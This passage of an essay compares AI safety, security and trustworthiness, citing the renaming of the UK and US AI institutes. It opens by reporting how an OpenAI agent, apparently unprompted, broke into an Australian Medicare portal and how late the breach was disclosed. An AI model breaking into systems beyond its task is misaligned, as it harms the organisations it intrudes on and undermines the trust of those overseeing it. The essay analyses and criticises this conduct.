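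Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. He said the portal held non-sensitive statistics and that investigators did not believe the agent had reached any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in November he called the direct implications "minor" but the incident "completely unacceptable".

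Under NIST's definition, this was barely a safety failure, because viewing some program files and spending figures endangered nobody's life or health. It was a safety failure under Lin and colleagues' definition, which includes unintended harm to an institution. Researchers who study advanced AI would care less about the files than about how the agent got them. When it could not get non-public data from one organisation, it broke into another. An agent that behaved the same way in a hospital's network might open patients' records or interfere with equipment.

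The portal's weakness was an ordinary security failure. It fits less well with Lin and colleagues' definition of *AI* security, which is about people attacking AI systems. Here the AI system was the attacker, and nothing in the published account suggests that anyone told it to break in. Whether the attack was intentional therefore depends on whether an AI agent can have intentions, which philosophers have not settled. It is simpler to describe the incident as an unsafe agent breaking into an insecure portal.

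Neither description covers the delay. OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its own staff had recorded what happened. Even if the agent had done no damage, the delay would have given the Australian government reason to trust the company less. Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was also unacceptable.

To its credit, OpenAI found the breach in its own records, reported it, apologised and offered to brief the agency's security staff. But its email read rather as if an outsider were doing the agency a favour. It said a model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions, and OpenAI sent it to the address outsiders use to report such flaws. An outsider who reports a flaw deserves thanks, but OpenAI's own agent had already been inside the server. The nine days after the email bear on a separate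 question, which is how far people should trust Services Australia to pass on bad news.

The agent overstepped its task much as Baier's babysitter did when he painted the nursery. Nobody had entrusted the agent with deciding which government servers to break into. This is a reason to distrust it, or the people who set it up without better limits, regardless of how much damage the breach did.

Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, and quickly notify the government of incidents such as "misaligned behavior". They could also face penalties for refusing independent checks of their models. If parliament passes these rules, a company that waits 83 days to report an incident could be breaking a safety law, and officials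 would not have to show that it is untrustworthy. A safety law can include a duty to be candid, though the Australian government announced this one only after a company had been slow to disclose a breach.

### New names for public institutes

Governments have also changed which of these words they use in the names of their institutions. On 14 February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* connects the new name with serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team to study criminal misuse, and the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

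In the same announcement, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start. But The Independent recalled that when Rishi Sunak's government set up the institute in 2023, he said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. If the institute had done little on bias, the government was mostly dropping a promise rather than ending existing work. However, the newspaper also reported that the institute's remit still included AI's wider effects on society when the change was made.

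The institute kept its tests of advanced models, including models from outside the UK. It also continued to cover risks that don't depend on misuse, which its new name might not suggest. In a statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) warned that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Lin and colleagues would put both bias and risks from the models themselves under safety. The government sent bias elsewhere but kept the other risks with the institute, so it was evidently sorting risks by how much they threaten the country rather than by whether anyone intends them.

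Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, was among the critics in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objects to the UK institute's closer work with the military, arguing that advanced models have weaknesses that could endanger national security if defence agencies use them. On that view, an AI security institute should be wary of the technology's military uses as well as its criminal ones.

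A few months later, the US Department of Commerce dropped "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute. Its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The department told the centre to assess foreign AI systems and "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

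CAISI stayed within NIST and continued to test models for dangers to national security. The announcement does not mention bias, privacy or wider social harms. Unlike Kyle, Lutnick did not mention that a model might cause serious harm without anyone misusing it. The word "demonstrable" could exclude dangers that nobody has yet observed, although by the end of 2026 people had already seen agents break into outside systems.

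Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from reducing long-term risks and answering to the public towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented it as the same core mission under a new name. Both readings fit the announcement, because the body could still test whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, but its duties now included arguing against other countries' rules.

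On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed a third body, the AI Safety Institute Consortium, as the NIST AI Consortium. The consortium began with more than 280 organisations that worked with NIST on guidelines and measurements. It will now focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, and promote American AI. It has six task groups, including one on evaluating AI and a group on chemical and biological security that NIST is restarting from the old consortium.

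Here too, the name appears to have changed more than the work, though it is still early. NIST promises in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that much of the earlier work will continue. One task group has "bias effects" in its title and will look for ways to deal with misinformation, which the White House told NIST in 2025 to remove from its risk framework. But the group's purpose is to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence, and NIST's description of it does not mention discrimination.

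NIST also controls how members describe the consortium. The only statement it allows them to make refers to "innovative and secure development and use of AI" and does not include the words "safe" or "trustworthy". Members can still work on safety there, but they may not publicly describe safety as the consortium's purpose.

### Narrow concepts and a broad one

The best argument for sticking to safety and security is that people can test for them without first agreeing about justice. People who disagree about whether the triage system should correct for past discrimination can still agree that an intruder should not be able to change a patient's score. The US order on "unbiased AI" reversed much of what the government meant by bias, but no one in Washington has proposed a similar change to what counts as a security breach, such as a stolen password.

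Narrow concepts also make it easier to choose the right tool and expert. Lin and colleagues argue that funders, regulators and researchers waste effort when they confuse accidents with attacks, as a hospital would if it bought a checksum to keep out an attacker. Similarly, an expert in preventing data theft may not know why software underrates women's pain.

But safety and security are less settled than this suggests. Coleman and colleagues find no consistent definition of "AI safety" in research or regulation. People who agree on a definition may still disagree about how many missed patients are too many. The renamings were also political decisions, although both governments presented their new priorities as a matter of serious or demonstrable risk.

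The argument for a broad concept of trustworthiness is that some wrongs don't fit well under either safety or security. The patients who wait 40 minutes longer because they need an interpreter are not in danger, and nobody has attacked the system. A hospital with a safety officer and a security officer might never learn of these delays. Someone applying NIST's seven characteristics would at least have to ask whether the system is fair. For similar reasons, Coleman and colleagues doubt that safety alone could justify using AI in many parts of society.

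The UK government replies that different teams can deal with different problems. This is reasonable, because experts on biological weapons are probably not the best people to judge whether triage software is fair to women. Kyle told Parliament that his department handles bias through other work, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of tackling discrimination.

The strength of the reply depends on whether those other teams have the access they need. The AI Security Institute works with the leading developers and tests their models, but Kyle did not say whether the teams responsible for bias would get the same access. Moving the work on bias out of the institute may do little harm if they get it, but without it they may be unable to examine the systems that cause the problem.
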